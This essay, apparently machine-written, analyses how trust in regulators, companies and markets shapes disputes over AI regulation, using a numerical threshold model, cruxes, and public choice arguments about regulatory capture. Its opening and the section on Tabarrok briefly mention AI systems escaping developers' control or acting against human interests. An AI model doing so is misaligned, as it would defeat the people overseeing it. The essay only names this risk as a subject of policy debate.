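# Trust in governments, companies and markets in disputes over AI regulation

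## What trust in institutions means in a dispute over AI rules

The regulation of artificial intelligence covers the laws, agency rules and industry commitments that shape how companies build and release AI systems. The sharpest arguments concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the risk that those models might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out large-scale cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. In the United States, Congress had passed few AI laws by late 2026, and the bills before it ranged from reporting duties to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at most intellectual tasks. People disagree about such bills partly because they see the danger differently and partly because they have different expectations of the institutions that would have to act, which include government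 agencies and courts, the AI companies, and the market in which those companies compete.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next thirty years that kills a large share of humanity. They read about a licensing bill that would bar companies from training or releasing a powerful model without government permission. Ruth supports it. She expects a federal office with its own testers to miss some dangerous models but catch others, and catching a few seems to her worth the delay. Daniel opposes it. He expects the office to fill up with people from the largest AI companies, who will approve those companies' models and delay everyone else's, leaving the danger unchanged and fewer outsiders able to spot it. Neither is being unreasonable, though how much their expectations must differ to lead them to opposite conclusions depends on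 the numbers.

If two people agree on the size of the danger but disagree about the rules, they will probably argue about AI, for example over whether a model could really design a pathogen or whether anyone would notice in time. That argument is unlikely to change either person's mind, because they don't disagree about the danger.

### Cruxes, and why they stay hidden

LessWrong's *Double Crux* defines a crux as a fact that would change a person's conclusion in the whole disagreement if they came to believe differently about it. (LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, devised the double crux technique.) In its example, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't. If either changed their mind about the crocodiles, the disagreement about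 swimming would end. In a longer text, also titled *Double Crux*, Alice demands more money for space exploration and Bob calls that a decadent waste. The text treats their disagreement as a clash between two models of the world, from which their conclusions follow.

By this definition, Daniel's view of the licensing office is a crux if he would support the bill once convinced that the office would have expert staff whom the industry could not pressure. If his original view of the office stayed the same and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 10 to 20 percent, but he still opposed the bill, then the size of the risk is not a crux for him, at least over that range.

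A crux is hidden when the person defends the conclusion with some other argument. Pablo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, connects cruxes with the "true rejection" that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about in 2008, the idea that critics often raise an objection that is not their real one and would still reject the view if that objection were fully answered. They are not necessarily being evasive. AI scenarios are new and vivid, while a person may have held a low opinion of federal agencies for twenty years and no longer think of it as a premise.

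Distrust of companies can also lead people to support regulation. In *AI and Trust*, a talk at Harvard in September 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the fear of an AI that destroys the earth to make paper clips a weird one. He still argued for strict laws on AI companies, because he expects profit-maximising firms to manipulate the people who use their products. Convincing him that extinction is impossible would barely change his case for regulation. Schneier is open about his reason, but plenty of people who share his view of corporations argue for regulation by talking about extinction.

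A disagreement may have no single hidden crux, because a person can have several reasons for a conclusion, each sufficient alone. If Daniel also thinks that licensing would give China the lead, he would still oppose it even if he came to trust the office. His distrust is one of his reasons, but it is not strictly a crux, because losing it would not change his conclusion.

Two people can also give the same number and still hold different beliefs about AI. Ruth may think the danger lies in a few companies whose data centres an inspector can visit, while Daniel may think that hundreds of small groups will be able to build the same systems within a year or two, or that nobody yet knows how to test a model for danger. One way to tell these beliefs about the technology from distrust is to ask whether Daniel would give the same power to someone else, such as a panel of independent scientists. If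 he would, he doubts the institution, but if he would refuse it to anybody, his doubt is probably about testing.

### Competence, motive and honesty

Researchers disagree about what trust is. *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains* describes a field with many trust-related concepts, each with its own set of measures. For disputes over AI rules, institutional trust can be defined narrowly as the expectation that an institution is competent, well motivated and honest enough to do a given task.

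The three parts go back to research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They traced it to how people perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Their model was about one individual trusting another inside an organisation, so applying it to a federal agency stretches it somewhat. Public administration researchers have extended the idea in a similar way. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* groups the material for its survey questions under competence, beneficence and integrity.

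A person or institution can have some of the qualities that earn trust, such as competence, good intentions and honesty, and lack others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who means well but does not know who in the company should hear what, and who ends up damaging the career of the person he wanted to help. Similarly, a regulator may want to protect the public and always report honestly, but be unable to tell whether test results show a dangerous model or a harmless one. A brilliant engineer in the same job who hopes to work next year for the company seeking approval would be competent, but her motives would be in doubt. A company may have the best safety researchers in the world and sincerely worry about its own models, but publish only the evaluations that went well.

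The remedy depends on which part is missing. Higher salaries and better equipment might fix the first office but would do little for the second, which needs rules on conflicts of interest. The company needs an outside auditor. Someone who says only "I don't trust the government on AI" has not said which of these remedies would change their mind.

Trust also depends on the task. Mayer and colleagues point out that people may trust an employee with technical analysis but not with meeting an important customer. Similarly, a person can trust the Department of Commerce to log incident reports without trusting it to judge whether a model is safe.

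In the 1995 model, honesty isn't enough for integrity, which means keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. If a company openly pursues profit and does exactly what it announces, people who think profit is a decent guide will see it as having integrity, but others won't. The two groups could agree on every fact about the company's conduct and still disagree about whether to trust it.

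People also have some trust before they see any evidence. Mayer and colleagues call this the propensity to trust and treat it as a stable trait that differs between people with upbringing, personality and culture. In the AI debate, a trust prior is the trust someone brings from earlier experience and politics, before looking at evidence about AI. This is a little more specific than a propensity to trust, because the same person can have high trust in companies and low trust in agencies, which a single general trait would not capture.

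### Trusting people and trusting systems

In his talk, Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is reliance on the character and intentions of a particular person, such as a friend, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably, whatever their intentions. He boards a plane without knowing the pilot because he trusts the airline to provide one who is trained and rested, and he eats in restaurants because their cooks work under health codes. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust, the only kind that works for a society of millions.

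Schneier thinks the basic mistake people make about corporations is to confuse the two. He calls corporations "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with". On that view, the sincerity of an AI company's head hardly matters compared with the penalties and checks around the company, which Schneier thinks only government can supply.

A reader who favors markets could draw on his own examples. He credits Uber with making a dangerous job safer through constant tracking and star ratings, and he thinks fast food is probably safer than food in expensive restaurants because of the chains' internal systems. Companies built these systems, though within a framework of law.

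Mayer and colleagues would object to his vocabulary because they distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees avoid bringing him any. They also say that people can cooperate without trust when an outside power will punish a betrayal. By this reasoning, a citizen who relies on an AI company only because a court would punish it is trusting the court rather than the company.

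The AI debate involves trust in governments, companies and markets. A government contains several institutions, and a person may trust judges but not agencies, or the armed forces but not Congress. The three-part definition applies most easily to companies. It fits markets badly because a market has no motives and cannot be honest. Trusting the market means expecting buyers to recognise unsafe products, firms to lose money by selling them, and news of failures to spread. A person can expect all that without thinking well of any firm.

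### What each policy asks the public to trust

A pause is a halt, voluntary or legally required, to training or releasing more capable models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, proposes a pause that would last until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. The House version would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and would let the agency's head adjust that threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Supporting such a pause means trusting the government to write the rules promptly and then lift the pause, and trusting that developers abroad will stop too or will not matter.

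Licensing requires people to trust officials to tell a dangerous model from a safe one and to refuse a powerful applicant. The Sanders–Casar bill also includes licensing. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and further approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Transparency duties require companies to disclose what they know. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shown to members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Under duties like these, the public has to trust companies to report truthfully and somebody outside to read the reports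 and act on them.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills now in Congress that would let people hold the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, including one from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Under this approach, the public has to trust courts to trace the damage to the right firm, and to trust that the prospect of paying will make firms take enough care beforehand.

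Under self-governance, a company sets and enforces its own rules, for example through a safety framework or a special board. The public has to trust the company to keep those rules when they become expensive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described raising the limits on its systems' intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If the company alone sets those limits, it also judges whether the techniques have improved enough.

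The details of a bill can be more revealing than its type. Several current proposals would allow a dangerous model to be halted, but they give that power to different institutions. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model by emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The risk would have to be imminent and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

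The judge's role will appeal to someone who fears a vindictive official but not to someone who fears a slow response. The same draft would allow companies to pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, which may satisfy a reader who doubts evaluators' honesty more than one who doubts their motives. Still, a clause is weak evidence of what its drafters believe, because Anthropic would have to obey this law and has a commercial reason to want a high bar whether or not it trusts the Commerce Department.

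### Four positions

Four broad positions recur in the debate. The table gives each in its plainest form.

| Position | Trusts most | Trusts least | Usual leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Voluntary exchange, with courts to enforce contracts and property | Agencies with discretionary power | Liability at most; against licensing and legal pauses |
| Market-optimist | Companies under competition | Regulators who must approve a product before release | Self-governance, perhaps light transparency duties |
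| Progressive | Public agencies that answer to voters | Large AI companies | Licensing, strict liability, often a pause |
| National-security | Their own country's defence and intelligence agencies | Rival governments, China's above all | Export controls and government testing; wary of a one-sided pause |

Libertarians and market-optimists often vote the same way on a bill, but for different reasons. Libertarians object to the regulatory power itself and would be uneasy about it even if capable people held it. Market-optimists mainly expect regulators to be slower and worse informed than the firms, and could in principle come to support a regulator that was at least as fast and well informed.

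People and governments mix these positions. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 takes a market-optimist stance by rejecting what it calls overly burdensome regulation and ruling out mandatory licensing before release, but it also contains measures against national security risks. Hawley, a Republican, is co-sponsoring a bill to expose AI companies to lawsuits. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Joey Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026) reports that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed a bill that would halt much of their employers' work, and that the president was resisting oversight that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for. The president's resistance is also a difficulty for progressives. A cabinet department answers to the president, so backing the Sanders–Casar bill means trusting the department through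 administrations that may not want it to do its job.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that people's existing trust or distrust of institutions influences their positions on AI rules more than their beliefs about AI do. If that is true, their opinion of regulators and big companies ten years ago should predict their view of licensing better than their estimate of the risk of catastrophe does. Persuading them that the regulator is sound should also change their view more than persuading them that the danger is greater. The weak claim is that existing trust or distrust sometimes decides a person's position. A few clear cases are enough to establish this, but not to show whether such people are one in fifty or the majority.

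Some evidence already points away from the strong claim. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path, and that he therefore supported a ban on developing superintelligence. His quoted remarks concern the technology and don't mention the competence of a federal department. A defender of the strong claim could answer that his real reason is hidden, but the same answer could be given to any statement, which would make the claim untestable. Testing it requires evidence other than the reasons people give, such as surveys. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), for example, measured trust in government and in AI companies alongside perceived risk.

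Even then, trust in institutions and beliefs about AI are hard to separate. Evidence about AI can change how much people trust the companies that build it, and trust in turn affects their estimates of the risk. Ruth probably assumes that regulators will do a fair job when she puts the risk at 10 percent, while Daniel probably reaches the same figure by assuming that they will not. If they were asked for the chance of catastrophe with no regulation at all, Ruth's figure should rise and Daniel's should hardly move, which would mean that they never agreed about how dangerous AI is.

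## When trust decides the conclusion and when it does not

Ruth and Daniel both said 10 percent, but their figures are comparable only if they answer the same question. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the licensing bill never passes. Three more numbers make a small model of their dispute:

- r is the share of that risk the rule removes if it works.
- q is the chance that the licensing office makes it work. A person's trust in the office goes in here.
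- h is the failure harm, the added risk the rule creates if the office turns out to be captured, incompetent or abusive. (A regulator is captured when the industry it regulates has come to shape the rules for its own benefit.)

With the rule, the risk falls to p − r·p if the office succeeds and rises to p + h if it fails. On average, then, the rule lowers the risk if

q·r·p > (1 − q)·h

and rearranging gives the level of trust above which the rule is worth having:

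q* = h / (r·p + h)

The model is crude, since a real office can succeed with some companies and fail with others. It also covers only risk, leaving out money, convenience and principled objections to licensing.

### Ruth and Daniel in numbers

Suppose r = 0.5 and h = 0.03, so a working rule halves the risk and a failed one adds three percentage points to it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Ruth puts the office's chance of success at 0.6 and Daniel at 0.2.

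| Risk without the rule (p) | Trust needed (q*) | Risk with the rule, by Ruth's estimate | Risk with the rule, by Daniel's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.75 | 2.6% | 4.2% | Both oppose |
| 10% | 0.375 | 8.2% | 11.4% | They disagree |
| 50% | about 0.11 | 36.2% | 47.4% | Both support |

At 50 percent, Daniel still thinks the office will probably fail. But a one-in-five chance of removing 25 points removes 5 points on average, while a four-in-five chance of adding 3 points adds only 2.4. At 2 percent, the rule can remove at most one point, so even Ruth thinks it isn't worth trying.

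On these numbers, they disagree whenever the risk lies between 4 and 24 percent. If Daniel's estimate rose from 10 to 20 percent, he would still oppose the bill, but at 25 percent he would change sides. The size of the risk is therefore a crux for him, though only a large change would move him. His opinion of the office is a crux too, because he would change sides if his risk estimate stayed at 10 percent and q rose from 0.2 to 0.4. When a person has two cruxes like this, it is misleading to say that trust "really" decides the matter.

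Beliefs about the technology can also decide the conclusion, because they affect r. If hundreds of small groups could build a dangerous model, licensing the big companies might remove only a tenth of the risk. With r = 0.1 and p = 10 percent, the threshold rises to 0.75, and Ruth should oppose the bill even if she trusts the officials as much as before. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), more of the world's existing hardware will be able to run dangerous projects if algorithms keep improving, so r might shrink over time.

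If h is zero, so is the threshold, and someone who expects the office to be merely useless has no reason to oppose it on grounds of risk. To oppose it, they need to believe either that failure does damage or that the rule has drawbacks even when it works. Complaints that officials are slow and ill-informed show that q is low, but not how large h is.

Doctors have reasoned this way since Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in 1975. Their formula, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give it in *The threshold model revisited*, is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with r·p and H with h gives q*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example at each extreme. Clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because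 it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Unlike a doctor who is unsure whether the patient is ill, Daniel is unsure whether the surgeon is any good.

### When the harm grows with the danger

So far h has stayed at three points however dangerous AI is. That suits some failures, such as an office that wastes a few good engineers on paperwork, but not others. If AI is powerful enough to kill most people, a government that controls it badly or selfishly can do far more damage than it could with a weaker technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses a long-term moratorium as a way to prevent catastrophe, but also says that centralised control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single US government project to build artificial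 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. If its design and execution were not cautious and secure enough, such a project might harm national security more than leaving development to private companies would.

Let the failure harm be proportional to the risk, so that h = k·p. Then p cancels out of the formula:

q* = k / (r + k)

With r = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the threshold is 0.375 at every level of risk, so Ruth supports the rule and Daniel opposes it whether the risk is 2 percent or 50 percent. At 50 percent, she expects the rule to lower the risk to 41 percent, and he expects it to raise the risk to 57 percent. More evidence that AI is dangerous won't settle their disagreement, which depends only on q, r and k.

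This version fails when p is very high, because no risk can exceed 100 percent. Someone who puts p at 90 percent can fear at most ten more percentage points of risk, so the threshold is at most about 0.18, and even Daniel would support the rule. So trust can matter at nearly every level of risk, but it matters less to people who think catastrophe is almost certain.

Only harm that the rule itself causes belongs in h. If governments would build military AI with or without a licensing office, the danger from it is already part of p.

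### "We have to try"

An exchange from April 2024 illustrates both versions of the model. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, posted on LessWrong, Tabarrok (2024) argued that governments' incentives would make AI more dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know its failures well but think "we have to try" because having no rules would be even more dangerous. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that the regulation some people want had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

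Kokotajlo's argument matches the bottom row of the table. He recalled telling Ngo that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and that this had made him seriously question whether their work was helping. Expecting capture would put his q below one half, but if p is 80 percent and h stays at three points, a q of 0.07 is enough.

Ngo's objection is that h may be large. He also connected it to p, saying that people who put the chance of doom at 10 percent were perhaps no longer natural allies of people who put it above 80. In the model, if a failed rule adds ten points of risk, the rule is justified only when the government has at least about a 67 percent chance of running it well if the risk is 10 percent, or a 20 percent chance if the risk is 80 percent. Two people who held those different views of the risk would therefore disagree about the rule even if both gave the government a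 40 percent chance of running it well. This suggests that the exchange was not about trust alone, since both men distrusted regulators and much of the distance between the camps Ngo described comes from p.

Ngo also objected to the reasoning itself. He borrowed a remark from Scott Garrabrant that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because their best hope is that they are wrong. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that catastrophe is certain and no rule can help, and otherwise thinks the risk is 5 percent. Their overall p is 81 percent, but the rule can only make a difference in the 5 percent case, where the threshold, with r = 0.5 and h = 0.03, is about 0.55. So even a very high p supports "we have to try" only if the rule could reduce the risk.

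Kokotajlo replied that he had only said that regulation often goes badly, and that Ngo's standard would mean refusing surgery to a patient who will probably die without it. The analogy works if the patient is that sick, but people in Ngo's 10 percent camp think the patient will probably live and that a bad surgeon is the greater danger.

They may have been thinking of different rules. Kokotajlo said he opposed generic increases in AI regulation. His minimal proposal was that companies should tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals and limits. His maximal proposal was to confine AGI research to a single United Nations project, with member nations voting on each major training run. A reporting duty has a small h, because a bad official can do little harm with it. The UN project could remove much more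 of the risk, but its failure would be correspondingly worse. A person could consistently support the reporting duty and oppose the UN project without changing their mind about governments.

Some participants weighed the outcomes differently. One commenter, Rudi C, held that human extinction was preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such differences in medicine by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it. If Ruth gave the harm of failure three times the weight, her threshold at 10 percent would rise from 0.375 to about 0.64, and she would narrowly oppose the bill. The 100 percent ceiling would also not apply to her, since she would regard some failures as worse than the catastrophe.

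Matthew Barnett argued that even a pause that worked would lead to deaths. Before the pandemic about 0.7 percent of people died each year, and he used this figure to estimate the deaths from a one-year pause, assuming that advanced AI would otherwise save lives. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who care mostly about those now alive, but guessed that a year's pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, so he found it hard to see how any intervention could help that much. His reasons for disliking strong controls also included totalitarianism and self-interested officials, but this part of the disagreement would have remained even if he had trusted the government completely.

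### The risk figure includes a view of companies

The risk without the rule, p, depends on what companies would do if left alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may recognise a danger and still release a system because it expects its competitors to do the same. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, records a comment that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the economy, while nobody could hold them liable if it caused human extinction. People who find these arguments convincing will estimate a higher p than people who expect customers and reputation to keep companies careful.

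For this reason, distrust of government alone does not determine whether someone supports the bill. Two people could both agree with Daniel that the licensing office has a 0.2 chance of working (q = 0.2) and still disagree about the bill. With r = 0.5 and h = 0.03, someone who trusts the companies and puts p at 5 percent needs q to be above about 0.55, and so opposes the bill. Someone who distrusts the companies and puts p at 30 percent needs q to be above only about 0.17, and so supports it.

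Economists now usually call the mistake of examining only one side the nirvana fallacy. Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) criticised the "nirvana approach", which compares an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal one, and recommended comparing real arrangements with each other. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private enterprise would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore finance it. Demsetz replied that examining private enterprise alone could not show that the government would do better. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this mistake to a figure-skating judge who watches the first skater and gives the prize to the second without seeing her perform. In the model, Arrow's mistake is finding a high p and assuming that q is 1.

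Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, applies Demsetz's criticism to proposals for licensing and auditing AI. He argues that supporters of these proposals point to companies' profit motive but don't explain why officials with less expertise and slower reactions would manage the risk better. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but Zhang is much less critical of his own claim that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily. He says self-regulation can work, especially when users can see the improvement. Users can see whether a chatbot gives foolish answers, but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

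Demsetz did not believe that markets are always better, though he may not have followed his own method. In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) accuses him of examining only one institution in a 1967 article on property. Cole says Demsetz counted the costs of managing shared property but did not estimate the cost of converting it to private property. Cole prefers the approach of Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1964 that the choice is between arrangements "which are all more or less failures", and of the legal scholar Neil Komesar. Komesar would compare the expected costs of a proposed remedy with the observed costs of the problem. Without such comparisons, Cole argues, each market failure leads to a government remedy, and when that fails, people call for the market again.

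The same problem came up in the comments on Tabarrok's post. A commenter called cousin_it asked why, if governments care only about their own borders and terms of office, anyone should entrust humanity's survival to firms that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms take the future into account better, because a retiring farmer who ruins his soil loses money when he sells the farm. He also granted that firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and said the question was whether we could rely on government to improve them. That is the right question, but the farmer example doesn't help much with extinction, because there would be no later sale in which the owner could lose money.

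### Questions that expose a trust crux

People seldom state their q, but a few questions can bring it out.

- Would you support this rule if a regulator you admire ran it? If an opponent says yes, trust in the institution is a crux.
- Would you still support it if the politician you trust least chose the regulator? This is the same test for supporters, who may be picturing a friendly administration.
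- What do you expect to happen if nobody passes any rule? Kokotajlo put this to Tabarrok, and the answer usually reveals how far a person trusts companies.
- How exactly would the rule make things worse, and would the same thing happen without it? A person with no answer may have a low q but has not yet given a reason for a high h.
- Would you change your mind if the risk were five times higher, or five times lower? Daniel would at 50 percent and Ruth would at 2 percent, provided that the failure harm stays fixed.

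The first question is the most useful, but the answers can be misleading. Daniel may say yes because he has in mind a regulator he admires for thinking the danger is exaggerated, who would approve nearly everything. His yes is then weak evidence about trust. The question works better if it describes the office instead, for example as one with expert staff whom the industry can't pressure and who share his estimate of the risk. A no is also ambiguous, since a libertarian who says he objects to the power itself may in fact distrust whoever gets the job next.

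## Distrust of regulators and the argument from capture

Public choice, a school of economics, supports Daniel's expectation that the licensing office will fail. It treats officials and politicians as people who follow their own incentives, as buyers and sellers do, and its best-known prediction is regulatory capture. Opponents of AI regulation combine several public choice claims into one argument, and a person can accept some and reject others.

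### How an industry might come to run its regulator

The argument starts with Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs each of 130 million households $3 a year and passes the money to five companies. Each company gains $78 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule. No household will study the rule to save $3, and any household that campaigned against it would share the benefit with all those that didn't. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake therefore tends to beat a large group whose members each have little.

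George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An established industry usually prefers limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Federal licensing later protected established truckers from new competitors. The number of licensed carriers fell even though the freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

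Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the theory now goes by that name. Capture doesn't require bribery. According to Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, it often happens because the industry knows more than the agency, because staff move between the two, or because companies influence which questions officials take up. An AI office would be vulnerable to at least the first of these, since much of what anyone knows about the newest models comes from the companies that train them.

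Bruce Yandle added sincere reformers to the theory in 1983. In his example, Baptists had religious reasons for wanting laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers wanted the same laws because the bans shut down their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could defend the laws with the Baptists' arguments and please the bootleggers too.

Officials also have their own incentives. An official who approves a model that later helps a hacker shut down a hospital will probably face hearings. If she blocks a model that would have helped doctors recognise a rare disease, the patients will never find out and nobody will blame her, so she has a reason to be too strict. She also has a reason to look for more things to regulate, because an agency with little to do may lose its budget.

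### The argument applied to AI

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the post that Kokotajlo and Ngo argued about, distinguishes misuse of AI by people from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests on their own. Tabarrok expects governments to write some reasonable rules against misuse, along with many costly ones that protect well-organised groups. He expects them to neglect misalignment, because most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries and most of the damage would come after today's politicians have left office. Governments also want powerful AI for their own purposes, including military ones. His prediction of neglect has held up only partly, since by late 2026 a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress, though the president was resisting oversight.

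Dean Ball, a policy researcher, worries about lobbying by groups that AI threatens. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, follows an imaginary official in an office like the one that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large AI models, would have created. She files safety certificates, and no catastrophe occurs. Then parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions press legislators to act. Her office understands the models and depends on those legislators for its budget, so she rereads the certificates, decides that a company's assurances are thin, and asks for its internal records. The legislators reward the office with more staff and wider powers. Ball says the story would work equally well with doctors, lawyers or any other threatened group with political influence.

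*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes this a general argument against a central regulator. Ball argues that a single agency with power over general-purpose models would give every profession threatened by AI one place to apply pressure, for example to demand that a licensed human review any AI work that competes with theirs. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He also says that these problems affect the regulation of almost any technology, so a reader could have held his view as a trust prior years before hearing of frontier models.

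Ball says free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse, and he proposes private oversight bodies authorised by government. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the source of much of his thinking on private regulators, warns that such bodies might help the companies that pay them cheat on the government's goals.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, places more of the blame on the industry. It casts the largest developers as the bootleggers and AI safety advocates, many of whom it grants are sincere, as the Baptists. The technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, so the largest developers would gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market cannot lobby against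 those rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes one method, in which firms promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors with different systems or less money will struggle to comply.

Ball thinks technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. So while R Street expects a captured regulator to favor the big developers, Ball expects it to harass them on behalf of other industries. An agency could do both at different times, but an opponent of a bill should be able to say which failure the bill invites, because the remedies differ. For example, cooling-off periods for staff who want to work for AI companies would not stop teachers' unions from influencing the agency.

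### Costly rules and dangerous rules

R Street says AI legislation invites capture whatever the size of the risks. That may be true, but whether capture is worth accepting depends on that size. If a captured office raises prices, delays products and protects big firms, the public loses money and useful services. These losses add nothing to h, the failure harm in the model of Ruth and Daniel's dispute. Likewise, in Ball's story, if the unions kept AI tutors out of schools, children might learn less, but making a pathogen would be no easier.

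Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can reject a rule for its cost alone, but someone with Daniel's estimate of the danger normally needs a reason to think the rule would make catastrophe more likely.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 forum post, offers four such reasons as short stories meant to illustrate patterns, not to make predictions. In one, a safety researcher wants to explore a model's untested abilities, but her manager orders her to fix its trouble recognising faces with tattoos and piercings because an agency's outdated rules require it. In another, a small group cannot get permission to use enough computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, while defence contractors with old government connections get permission easily. In the other two, a national ban drives research to countries that care less about safety, and a licensing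 law outlaws useful open models and lets three companies take over the economy and most of the government.

The story about faces is probably the most plausible, since safety staff have limited time. But the researcher had already searched for dangerous abilities for two months without finding any, and her manager had been shielding her from an impatient boss, so commercial pressure might have ended her search even without the agency. The story about the ban requires other countries to stay out of the ban and to catch up within a few years. The licensing story ends with a few companies in control, so it adds to h only for people who count that as a catastrophe. It also requires the companies to gain more power under licensing than they would have without it.

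Three of the four stories also depend on strong powers, such as rationing computing power, banning research or refusing licences. A duty to report incidents could waste a safety team's time, but it could not drive research abroad or outlaw open models. The claim that regulation raises the risk of catastrophe is therefore much stronger against some rules than others, while the claim that it is costly applies to nearly all of them.

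### Evidence of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about what capture would look like in American policy on general-purpose AI and how companies might bring it about. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials address, came up in 15 interviews. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned capture of academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of information. Seven mentioned deference to high-status firms, and seven mentioned the media.

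These figures show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works, and 17 people could easily share the same assumptions. The interviews are more useful for learning which outcomes the experts feared. Their main fear was that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger transparency and ethics requirements, and procedural safeguards. Their findings support Daniel's low estimate of q, the office's chance of success, but not his conclusion that the country would be safer without the office.

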